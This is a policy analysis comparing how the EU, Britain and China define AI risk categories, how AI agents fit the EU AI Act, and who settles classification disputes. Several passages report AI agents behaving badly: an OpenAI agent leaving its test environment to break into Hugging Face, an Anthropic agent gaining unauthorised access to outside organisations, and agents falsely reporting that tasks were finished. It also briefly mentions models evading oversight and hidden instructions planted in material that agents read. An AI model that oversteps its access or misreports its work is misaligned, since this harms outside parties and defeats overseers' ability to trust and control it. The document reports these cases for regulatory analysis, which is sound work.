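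A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the six original dangers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out how the experts chose them. Besides applying the legal definition, they asked whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess part of it. The last question favours harms that somebody already measures, much as the American bee tests favoured deaths, though discrimination still met the criteria in December.

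The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the main list to the risks for potential consideration, and gave two reasons. The experts had narrowed the main list to risks specific to the models' most advanced capabilities, and they thought that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. Privacy, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, which had been on a secondary list the previous December, also became risks for potential consideration.

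Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that politicians who had negotiated the Act sent the Commission a letter saying that treating rights and democracy as voluntary matters "was never the intention" of their agreement. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, suspected American pressure. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, took the letter's suggestions on the law's scope seriously and promised further discussion.

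Civil-society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 sent their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). It objected that the draft replaced an investigation of risks with a selection of risks by the companies. The drafters had defended the change partly on the grounds that compliance would be easy, since many companies already used a similar safety framework. The groups replied that only one of those company frameworks made any meaningful attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. If so, by adopting the companies' method, the drafters also adopted its neglect of these risks.

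The final Code partly reversed this. Signatories must now list possible risks under five headings, one of which is fundamental rights, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent. They then decide which of these risks are systemic, but they must treat the four specified dangers as systemic regardless of their own judgment. Among those four, the entry on manipulation mentions fundamental rights and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the final Code a compromise and finds almost no other reference to fundamental rights in the four entries.

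Companies responded differently. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It objected to the selected risks and wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns. Meta refused to sign the final Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it accepted the four dangers but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. In a safety framework from August 2025, one developer uses the four as its primary categories and promises to look for others, which suggests that the list strongly shapes company practice.

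### A fault that every model shares

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model gives lower marks to job applications from people with foreign-sounding names. Under the second draft of the Code, the developer would have had to treat this as a systemic risk if the effect was large and illegal. Under the final Code, it adds discrimination to its longer list of risks, then checks whether the risk meets the Act's definition, which includes being specific to high-impact capabilities. If much weaker models show the same bias, the developer can answer that the risk is not specific to those capabilities and stop there. This makes a fault easier to exclude when it is common among ordinary models.

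The disagreement is about the word "specific". In the statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The politicians read the same definition to mean that high capability determines which models belong in the class, and that the developer of any model in the class must examine all its large-scale effects.

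The drafters' reading fits the operative sentence better, since "specific" has to exclude something. It also leaves a role for fundamental rights. For example, a model able to sift millions of private messages for a government would threaten privacy because of its advanced abilities. But this reading gives little weight to the preamble's examples, such as discriminatory content, which weak models also produce.

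CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of an American digital-rights organisation, argues that discrimination can meet even the strict test. It cites research on African American English which found that larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If a prejudice grows with scale, a developer can hardly dismiss it as a leftover from weaker models. The research covers only one dialect and does not show that every bias grows with scale, so the argument depends on someone testing each case, which a developer that has set discrimination aside has little reason to do.

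### Do other laws cover the rest?

The drafters named four alternatives: the AI Act's own rules for systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. An employer's ranking tool built on the prejudiced model would be high-risk, and its provider would have to deal with discrimination, but a general chatbot that advises job seekers on careers that suit them would normally not be high-risk.

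CDT argues that even the high-risk rules may not cover a fault in the underlying model, because they apply only to risks that a tool's provider can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving adequate information. This slightly overstates the problem, since the provider can test its tool and switch to another model. But it cannot repair the model, and 200 providers might each have to discover the same fault. The third draft would have required the model's developer to record how it looked for bias in its training data, but not to share that record with providers.

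The other three laws fit less closely. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers a model developer only if the developer also runs one. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated large companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to many models, but authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. The drafters were right that existing law still applies to the removed harms, but each law covers only some of the places where a fault in a model could surface.

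### Britain: from frontier to security

The term "frontier AI" entered policy in the summer of 2023. That July, a paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI used it for highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. Anderljung later became a vice-chair for the EU's Code, which partly explains why the British and European lists look alike.

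The British government changed its vocabulary quickly. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. For its summit at Bletchley Park that month, it defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This definition, which is close to the Act's "high-impact capabilities", directs attention to the newest models. It excludes an older model that advises millions of people, however much harm that model does.

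The list of dangers was still fairly wide. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms. A discussion paper for the summit included bias, labour market disruption and a degraded information environment among societal harms. In February 2024 the new institute published early results, including a test in which a language model's career advice varied with a young person's social class and sex.

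On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from its scope.

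Both descriptions were partly right. The institute kept studying some effects on society, and its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI included survey evidence that about a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company. It also gained a team, shared with the Home Office, that works on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Britain thus explicitly prioritised a harm that the EU's drafters never put on their main list. But work on bias and studies like the one on career advice no longer fit the institute's stated mission.

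The change took one press release. The institute has no regulation to enforce and tests models with their developers' permission, so its list of risks is a work programme that a minister can change at will, which makes it quicker to revise than the Code. But the institute can test some models before release, while the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission usually cannot, so they would learn of a biased model from its effects.

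### China: services that can mobilise the public

China's main category depends on a service's influence on the public. It covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase comes from 2018 rules that targeted forums, microblogs, chat groups, live streaming and anything else that gives people a way to express views or act together. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reused the category in its 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms and its 2023 rules for generative AI. As Chun and colleagues note, China has regulated AI one use at a time, and the category links the separate rules.

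A recommendation service in the category has ten working days after launch to file its name, field of use, type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The regulator publishes part of each filing. The first batch, in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms, including the one the delivery company Meituan uses to assign orders to couriers. Assigning orders has little to do with public opinion, so officials evidently read the category broadly.

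In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public needs a security assessment. A technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, required the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight were violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion and harm to the national image, and nine were discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits. The rest included commercial violations and breaches of individual rights. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 900 answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of those it should.

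By the end of 2024, the Chinese regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. It therefore had a count of public chatbots and a test file on each, which few other governments had. The files also covered discrimination, which is not among the EU's four compulsory dangers. But the tests look for discriminatory statements, so they would not detect a bank's internal program that rejects applicants from one province. The generative AI rules would not cover that program either, because they exclude systems that a company does not offer to the public. The 31 risks also barely cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A separate governance framework from the national standards committee lists such misuse and loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

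A newer category concerns emotional attachment. In December 2025 China's regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft proposed a security assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 active each month, reminders after two hours of continuous use, and a requirement that a human take over if a user talks about suicide. The rules would cover a companion chatbot that works only from typed text, which the EU does not classify as an emotion recognition system.

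### Four questions, three answers

| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hands over information? | Developers of models with systemic risk | Nobody by law; some developers volunteer access | Companies offering covered services to the public |
| Which office looks? | The AI Office | The AI Security Institute, which cannot impose penalties | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial branches |
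| Which harms come first? | Four dangers from advanced models | National security and crime | Forbidden or discriminatory content |
| What falls into the remainder? | Rights harms that developers judge not to be systemic | Bias and limits on free speech | Many internal tools; help with weapons and hacking |

### Is a short list worth its cost?

The best argument for a short list is the severity of the dangers on it. If an AI-assisted pathogen could kill a million people and had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a great deal of testing. If the chance were one in ten million, the average would be a tenth of a death a year. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth, so people who agree about the value of a life can still disagree about the list.

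CDT Europe (2024) argued in its comments on the first draft that the experts had their priorities reversed. It saw little evidence that current models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, and plenty of evidence that they discriminated. It also expected developers to put the named risks first, even if the list was described as incomplete. Its view of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons has since become harder to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people who had basic training make CBRN weapons. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

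The second argument is that expertise is scarce. Testing whether a model helps with a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and often classified knowledge. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public AI benchmarks with the Code's list of risk sources and found that most of the benchmark questions concerned false or invented answers, while none tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. Without a compulsory list, developers might have kept measuring what was easy to measure. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that an over-complex Code would use up "finite risk management resources".

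A longer list can also threaten rights. CDT Europe wanted more harms to rights included, but warned that vague entries such as disinformation could push developers to suppress legitimate speech. It proposed narrower definitions. Removing discrimination from the list is odd because the law already has tests for it, which make it easier to define than disinformation.

The scarcity argument is a reason to spend most on the four dangers, but not to drop the rest. Biologists who study pathogens would not be the ones testing a model for prejudice, and outsiders can do much of that testing cheaply. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) tests models on scenarios built from the European Convention on Human Rights. In one test, it gives a model the same scenarios twice, once with instructions to defend individual liberty and once with instructions to defend state authority,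 and lowers the model's score if the answers differ widely. The nine scores run from 0.2 to 75.4, with higher scores better. They depend on how the scenarios were chosen and graded, but a spread that wide suggests that the models differ in ways a regulator might want to know about.

Requiring each developer in the class to run one discrimination test and publish the results would cost very little compared with training a model. An understaffed AI Office might not read the results closely, but equality bodies, journalists and companies choosing a model for their hiring software could.

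## AI agents, which have no category of their own

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software, with little human involvement. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. The AI Act does not define agents, so officials learn about them only through classes that legislators designed for other purposes.

### From answering to acting

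Suppose an online furniture shop uses a language model to handle complaints, and a customer reports that a table arrived with a cracked leg. If the shop runs a chatbot, the model writes a reply explaining the refund policy, and an employee then looks up the order and sends the refund.

If the shop runs an agent, a program gives the model the email and a list of tools, such as an order search, a refund function and an email account. The model still produces only text, but the program treats some of that text as commands. When the model writes a command to search for the order, the program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a command to refund €240, the program issues the refund, and the cycle continues until the task is finished. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this loop and by their access to tools.

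An agent's power to do harm depends heavily on its tools. Osmond and Jego point out that a very large model that only writes text cannot act, while a small, old one can be highly agentic if it runs in a loop and has permission to change a live database. The AI Act's main test for models is training compute, which does not reflect this difference because connecting a model to a payment system requires no further training.

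Permissions also restrain an agent more reliably than instructions do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, since the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may persuade the model to break it. The surrounding program should not offer a delete command. An inspector would learn more about what the shop's agent could do wrong from its list of tools than from a description of the model.

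### What counts as an agent

In February 2026 the OECD, whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted, published a comparison of how 18 sources define agents. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, all 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, most mentioned autonomy, and only four mentioned data or input. Inference, which a system must perform to count as AI under the AI Act, was often only implicit.

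The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that companies often use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach a goal. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for longer, with minimal supervision.

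Osmond and Jego compared the technical documentation of six developers with eleven texts, ranging from the AI Act and British data protection guidance to a bank's press release. The definitions conflict even over a case as simple as the furniture shop's single agent.

| Who defines it | What the definition requires | Does the shop's agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, for "agentic AI" | Several coordinated agents | No, it is only an "AI agent" |
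| European Data Protection Supervisor, for "agentic AI" | A system that directs several agents | No |
| European Commission's 2025 industry report, for "agentic AI" | A multi-agent system | No |
| New Zealand's business ministry, for "agentic AI" | A system that designs its workflow and uses tools | Yes |
| New South Wales government, for "AI agent" | Software that acts towards a goal and adapts through learning | Doubtful, because its model does not learn |
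| Osmond and Jego, for "agentic AI" | Multi-step action through tools, with minimal human intervention | Yes |

The number of agents in a system would be a poor legal boundary. A law that put extra duties on multi-agent systems would exempt the shop's agent, which can spend money, and cover two agents that only exchange drafts of a newsletter. Osmond and Jego are right about this, although the OECD was describing how people use the words, not proposing a legal test.

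Definitions also conflict over autonomy. The OECD's comparison has four levels: a system may only recommend an action, act after a human approves, act unless a human stops it, or act entirely alone. Osmond and Jego reject such scales because adding a loop to a model changes its structure, which is not a matter of degree. But the shop could run the same loop with human approval for every refund, for refunds above €100, or for none. If the agent pays 300 refunds a day, that setting determines whether an employee sees all, some or none of them. A scale is therefore useful for describing agents, even if it is a bad way to decide what counts as one.

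The third conflict is over whether agents learn. The New South Wales government describes agents as adapting continuously, but Osmond and Jego note that the model inside a typical agent does not change while people use it. An agent's apparent memory is usually stored text that the program adds to the model's input. Osmond and Jego worry that a law based on "learning" could require a new assessment of a system that had not changed. They are right about the model, but stored text can still change how the agent behaves. If the shop's agent saves a note that customers in one postcode often make false damage claims, it may treat later customers from there differently, even though its model and tools are the same.

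The survey has weaknesses. Osmond and Jego criticise officials for using human terms such as "reasoning" and "planning", but their own proposed definition describes a system as "perceiving context" and "planning". They also judge Singapore by a general framework from 2020, although its government published a separate one for agentic AI in January 2026.

They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of AI agents as of March 2026. In August, Darous (2026) still found no universally accepted definition in *Agentic AI*, an article from the French data protection authority's research lab. The governments that have defined agents, including New Zealand, New South Wales and Singapore, did so in non-binding guidance. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, set out its own understanding only for the purposes of a report, and warned that companies' marketing terms can differ from those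 in scientific literature.

American federal work has concentrated on technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general risk framework that does not define agents separately. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on agent security, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Nannini and colleagues, the subjects of the request included hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, poisoned data, and systems that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. The request also covered how an agent should identify itself to other software. The international bodies behind ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, are amending it and are expected to add definitions of agents. Those definitions could later be adopted in legislation, as the OECD's definition of an AI system was.

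### One agent in the AI Act

The European Commission holds that the AI Act does not need a new category for agents. Its guidance page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, treats the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model as "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". In April, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Act as covering agents mainly through its general-purpose rules, together with its transparency requirements (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

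The furniture shop's agent involves several companies. A large developer trained the model, a software firm built the agent around it, and the shop uses the agent. A payment company and an address database supply tools.

The agent counts as an AI system but is not high-risk, because customer service is not on the Annex III list. The software firm must still design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Nannini and colleagues argue that this duty should extend beyond the customer, for example to a warehouse employee who receives an email from the agent. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation also apply, which could matter if an agent learned to wear down customers until they dropped their complaints.

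If the shop lets the agent decide who may pay for a sofa in instalments, the agent becomes high-risk, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list. Its model and program stay the same. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The two may use identical technology, but the CV screener has to meet the full set of high-risk requirements, while the note summariser only has transparency duties.

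If the software firm sells its agent for almost any task, the firm must meet those requirements under the Commission's disputed reading. If the firm has consistently excluded such uses, the shop becomes the provider instead. The 2026 amendments then require the firm to give the shop documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that this duty disappears if the firm has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The shop would then have to document an agent that it did not build and might not be able to inspect.

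The software firm could not avoid the class by splitting the credit decision among three smaller agents, one to fetch payment records, one to summarise them and one to write to the customer, because the draft guidelines would still count the linked components as one system. This rule suits a product that one company assembles, but it is harder to apply if the shop's agent finds another company's agent online and uses it for a single request, because nobody has sold the two agents together.

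The Act regulates the model separately. Autonomy and use of tools can put even a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, and the Code of Practice requires developers of models in that class to test them with the tools and software that would turn them into agents. Loss of control is one of the four dangers that developers must consider, and the Code lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. It also lists possible safeguards, such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers may choose among them.

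| Company | Role under the Act | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, if its model poses systemic risk | Provider of a general-purpose model | Notice of the model, serious incident reports and, if it signed the Code, its safety framework and a report on the model |
| Software firm | Provider of an AI system | Nothing routine for customer service; from December 2027, registration and incident reports if it sells the agent for credit decisions |
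| Shop | Deployer, or provider if it adds credit decisions itself | Nothing routine for customer service; from December 2027, an assessment of effects on people's rights if the agent assesses credit |
| Payment company and address database | None | Nothing |

The AI Office receives the model developer's reports but would usually not supervise the agent. Under the 2026 amendments, it supervises both the model and the agent only if the same company made them.

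### Bounded products, stable risks, clear roles

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act depends on three unstated assumptions: that a system has definite limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that different companies have clearly separate roles. The furniture shop's agent fits poorly with all three, because the shop can add tools, the agent can save notes that change its behaviour, and the shop can become a provider by accident.

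Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, and a few trials cannot show how often agents fail. But the trials do show that success in one office did not reliably predict success in another, which is a problem for a law that relies on assessing systems before they are sold.

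Several high-risk requirements also assume that an AI system is a tool that gives answers. Providers must state their system's accuracy, but no single allocation is correct for an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance, an example from Gardhouse and colleagues. Providers must also let a human stop the system in a safe state. That works for a system that recommends a refusal, but stopping an agent does not cancel an email it has sent or money it has paid out.

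The law puts the lightest duties on the company with the most control at that point. The furniture shop chooses the agent's tools, its spending limit and which actions need approval. If the agent were high-risk, the shop would have to follow the software firm's instructions, monitor the system, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to install the more complex oversight measures that a provider might recommend.

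Nannini and colleagues defend the absence of a category for agents as a deliberate choice. Legislators wanted to regulate systems by what they do, so that the law would not need a new definition whenever designs changed. An agent's legal position depends on where it operates, what actions it takes and whose rights they affect. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than spend effort on whether the product counts as an agent.

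Yet in the same paper, published in April 2026, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider has to show that the system stays within the limits it assessed, which it cannot do if it cannot detect a departure from them. The amendments have since postponed the high-risk rules, so a company can still sell such an agent for credit decisions until they start to apply in December 2027.

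The two papers still agree that agents behave in ways not covered by the assessment a provider makes before sale. They differ on whether strictly applying the existing rules is an adequate response. A defender of the Act can argue that an agent whose behaviour nobody can document should not decide who gets credit, and that the law exists to keep such agents off the market. But this works only if the provider admits that its agent's behaviour drifts or an authority finds out, and it does nothing about the many agents outside the listed uses. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 agent products from 2025 in which fewer than a fifth of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than a tenth reported external safety evaluations.

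A new legal class called "AI agent" might not help, because officials would first have to choose between definitions that conflict on the furniture shop. A duty to disclose the actions a system can take without approval, such as paying money, running code or writing to strangers, would be easier to check. It would fit the neutral approach that Nannini and colleagues defend, and would give authorities some of the information that Gardhouse and colleagues find missing.

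### Long chains, other agents and drift

Small errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Testers also cannot try every route an agent might take through a task in advance. Nannini and colleagues put the upper limit on the number of routes at k^n, where k is the number of tools and n the number of steps. An agent with ten tools could take up to a million routes through a six-step task.

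A long chain also makes it hard to say which company's product caused the harm. Suppose the shop's agent finds an old address in the database, sends three payment reminders there and then reports the customer to a debt collector. The model wrote clear letters, the database returned the record it held, and the shop had approved the use of a collector. Providers must report serious incidents only when they can establish a causal link to their system or model, which Gardhouse and colleagues expect to be difficult when several components contributed.

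The database company would have no duty to help. Tool makers are generally not model or system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information. Nannini and colleagues note that no contract can exist in advance if an agent chooses its tools while running. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise, so the agent's own account may be unreliable too.

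Harm can also arise between agents that each behave acceptably when tested alone. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing programs appear to have learned to keep margins high without an agreement between the owners. These programs were much simpler than today's agents, so the research is evidence that automated systems can settle on a harmful pattern, but not that language models will. Annex III does not list petrol pricing, so a competition authority could investigate, but no AI authority would have a record of the programs. The Code's reference to collusion would not fill this gap, because the Code applies to developers of the largest models, who cannot see how thousands of customers' agents interact in a market.

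Drift after release is the hardest of these problems to fit into the Act. The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues separate three cases. Choosing among tools the provider has documented and tested is normal behaviour. Retraining the model on customers' data after release may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest case is an agent that combines its tools in unexpected ways or builds up memories that gradually alter what it does.

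The furniture shop's note about a postcode is an example of this last case. Suppose the shop tells the agent to reduce unpaid bills, and over three months the agent saves 200 such notes. It then stops offering instalments to most people from two districts. Nobody has updated the software, so the modification has no date. The EU's general guide to product rules has a test for software changes, but the test was written for separate updates. The agent has also begun to assess creditworthiness, which changes its class, perhaps without the software firm or the shop noticing.

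Nannini and colleagues propose that providers regularly save copies of an agent's tools, memory and rules, monitor its behaviour against the original assessment, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a set limit. With weekly copies, an inspector could find when the refusals began and which notes preceded them. The high-risk rules require logging and monitoring, which could support this practice. But they would apply to the shop's agent only once somebody recognised that it was making credit decisions.

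### When a test reaches the outside world

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic agent gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as the first test of the limits of the EU's rules.

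The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. The requests, which Virkkunen announced in October, covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

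The EU's categories did cover the danger. Both companies had signed the Code, which committed them to assessing loss of control and cyberattacks. It is uncertain, however, whether the Act applies to the activity. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach and that some argue an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before its provider puts it on the market.

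The strongest argument for the exemption is that these were tests. Companies need to find out in private what an agent will do, and a developer that feared a fine for every alarming result might test less. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act describes that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that gets out by accident does not easily fit that description, because nobody had planned a trial on Hugging Face.

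There are two good arguments against applying the exemption. First, if the model inside an agent was already on sale, its developer already had duties under the Act, and a private test of a new use would not suspend them. Second, the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A developer's most capable models spend some time unreleased, and the exemption is most likely to hold during that period because neither argument fully covers a new model that has never been released.

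The exemption is meant to protect experiments that stay inside the laboratory, and it is hard to see why it should cover one that breaks into another company. But a court would have to interpret the text as well as its purpose, and the exception for real-world testing suggests that legislators considered deliberate trials but not escapes.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December. If the research exemption applies, a developer could connect an unreleased agent to the internet for a test, and the AI Office would depend on the developer or the victims to report an accident.

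## Who settles a disputed boundary

The AI Office will probably give the first official answer on whether the research exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test, and the EU's Court of Justice may make the final decision. Few disputed boundaries get that much attention. Usually a company decides which class its product belongs to, and its answer stands because nobody objects. If somebody objects, the answer can change in six other places, which differ considerably in who can get a hearing.

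| Decider | Force of the answer | Who can take part | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Stands until an authority overrules it | The provider and its lawyers | Staff time and legal advice |
| Commission guidelines | Not binding, though authorities will probably follow them | Anyone during a consultation; governments and the Advisory Forum for longer | Time to study a long draft |
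| Harmonised standards | A company that follows them is presumed to comply | Experts sent by national standards bodies; a few EU-funded groups | Years of meetings, often with fees |
| National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Binding on the company, which can appeal | Anyone can complain | Little, for a person who knows about the system |
| Commission amendments to the list | Law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Experts from governments; others by lobbying | Staff who can follow the file |
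| New legislation | Law | The Parliament and the Council; others by lobbying | Months or years of work in Brussels |
| Court of Justice | Final | The parties to a case, governments and EU institutions | Legal fees and years of waiting |

### One complaint, from the provider to the court

The Commission's draft guidelines describe a program that checks whether a student's typing and mouse movements are consistent with cheating. Suppose a company sells this program to universities, classifies it as not high-risk under the exemption for improving finished human work, and writes down its reasons. A student who fails an exam after such a check has no part in that classification and may not know which program the supervisor used.

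The draft guidelines support the company. The student could have objected for free in the public consultation, but only by finding one example in a document of 451 numbered paragraphs before 23 July 2026, which may have been long before the accusation. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for national authorities (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). An authority with few specialists has good reason to use them that way.

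Some organisations get more opportunity to give their views. The AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice, has about 180 members and discussed the draft at its first meeting. Abel Dantas, who sits on the forum for a Portuguese technology cooperative, reports in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are members. Eight of the industry members are from the United States, more than from most EU countries. Members are unpaid, which matters less to a company that sends an employee with a team and a budget than to a charity that has to spare someone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair from CDT Europe for its non-commercial members and one from the analytics firm Starkdata for its commercial members.

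Harmonised standards would not help the student, because they describe how to build and run a high-risk system and so matter only once a system is in that class. The Commission requests these technical standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and the law presumes that a company following one meets the duties it covers. The standards largely determine what the class requires, for example how a provider has to measure accuracy. Experts join the committees that write them through national standards bodies, which often charge for a seat. The EU helps fund a few organisations to represent consumers, workers and small firms there, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

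The student's best chance is a complaint to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The authority can demand the company's written assessment and disagree with both it and the Commission's example. An equality body could also ask the authority for documents, although an exempt program may have few beyond that assessment. If the authority does nothing, the student is in a weak position, because the AI Act has no equivalent to the GDPR's explicit right to take a data protection authority to court for ignoring a complaint. The student would have to depend on national law.

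The AI Office, rather than a national authority, decides if the company that made the program also made the general-purpose model inside it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and some police, border and financial uses. A national authority that suspects a breach has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. The AI Office can also accept commitments from a company, make them binding and close the case. That may get a product fixed sooner, but no court rules on the boundary, so the next company can dispute it again.

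The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses, and the conditions for exemption, through a delegated act. It consults experts from the member governments, and then the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. They can block the text but not rewrite it. A students' union could lobby for a change if it had someone to follow the process.

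The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the AI Act means, but the student cannot bring a question to it directly, because a national court has to refer it. A company fined by the AI Office can sue at EU level, where the judges may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Determined outsiders do sometimes get a ruling through a national court. In 2015 the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups challenged French rules that exempted plants altered by newer mutation techniques from the law on genetically modified organisms. The French court referred the question, and in 2018 the Court of Justice held that those plants were not exempt. In 2023 the Commission proposed a law to exempt many of them.

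### Paragraph 12

Many companies sell assistants that can draft an email, summarise a contract or rank 30 job applicants. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), another law firm's note, starts from the view that the user chooses the assistant's purpose, so an employer who uses it to rank applicants may become the provider.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat an assistant as high-risk from the day it went on sale if its maker presented it as useful for almost anything and did not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. Any limits would have to be clear, concrete and coherent in all the company's material, from the contract to the advertisements. DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks the standard may be hard to meet because many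 companies promote their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public administration.

Suppose a company sells three versions of the same assistant. The first is high-risk because its web page shows a personnel manager using it to rank CVs, which contradicts terms of service that forbid use in recruitment. The contract, manual and advertisements for the second rule out every use in Annex III, so it stays outside the class, and an employer who ranks CVs with it anyway becomes the provider. The third has the same written exclusions, and its developer has also trained the model to decline such requests. Paragraph 12 treats the third version no better than the second, because the paragraph covers how a company describes its product and does not require the product to refuse anything.

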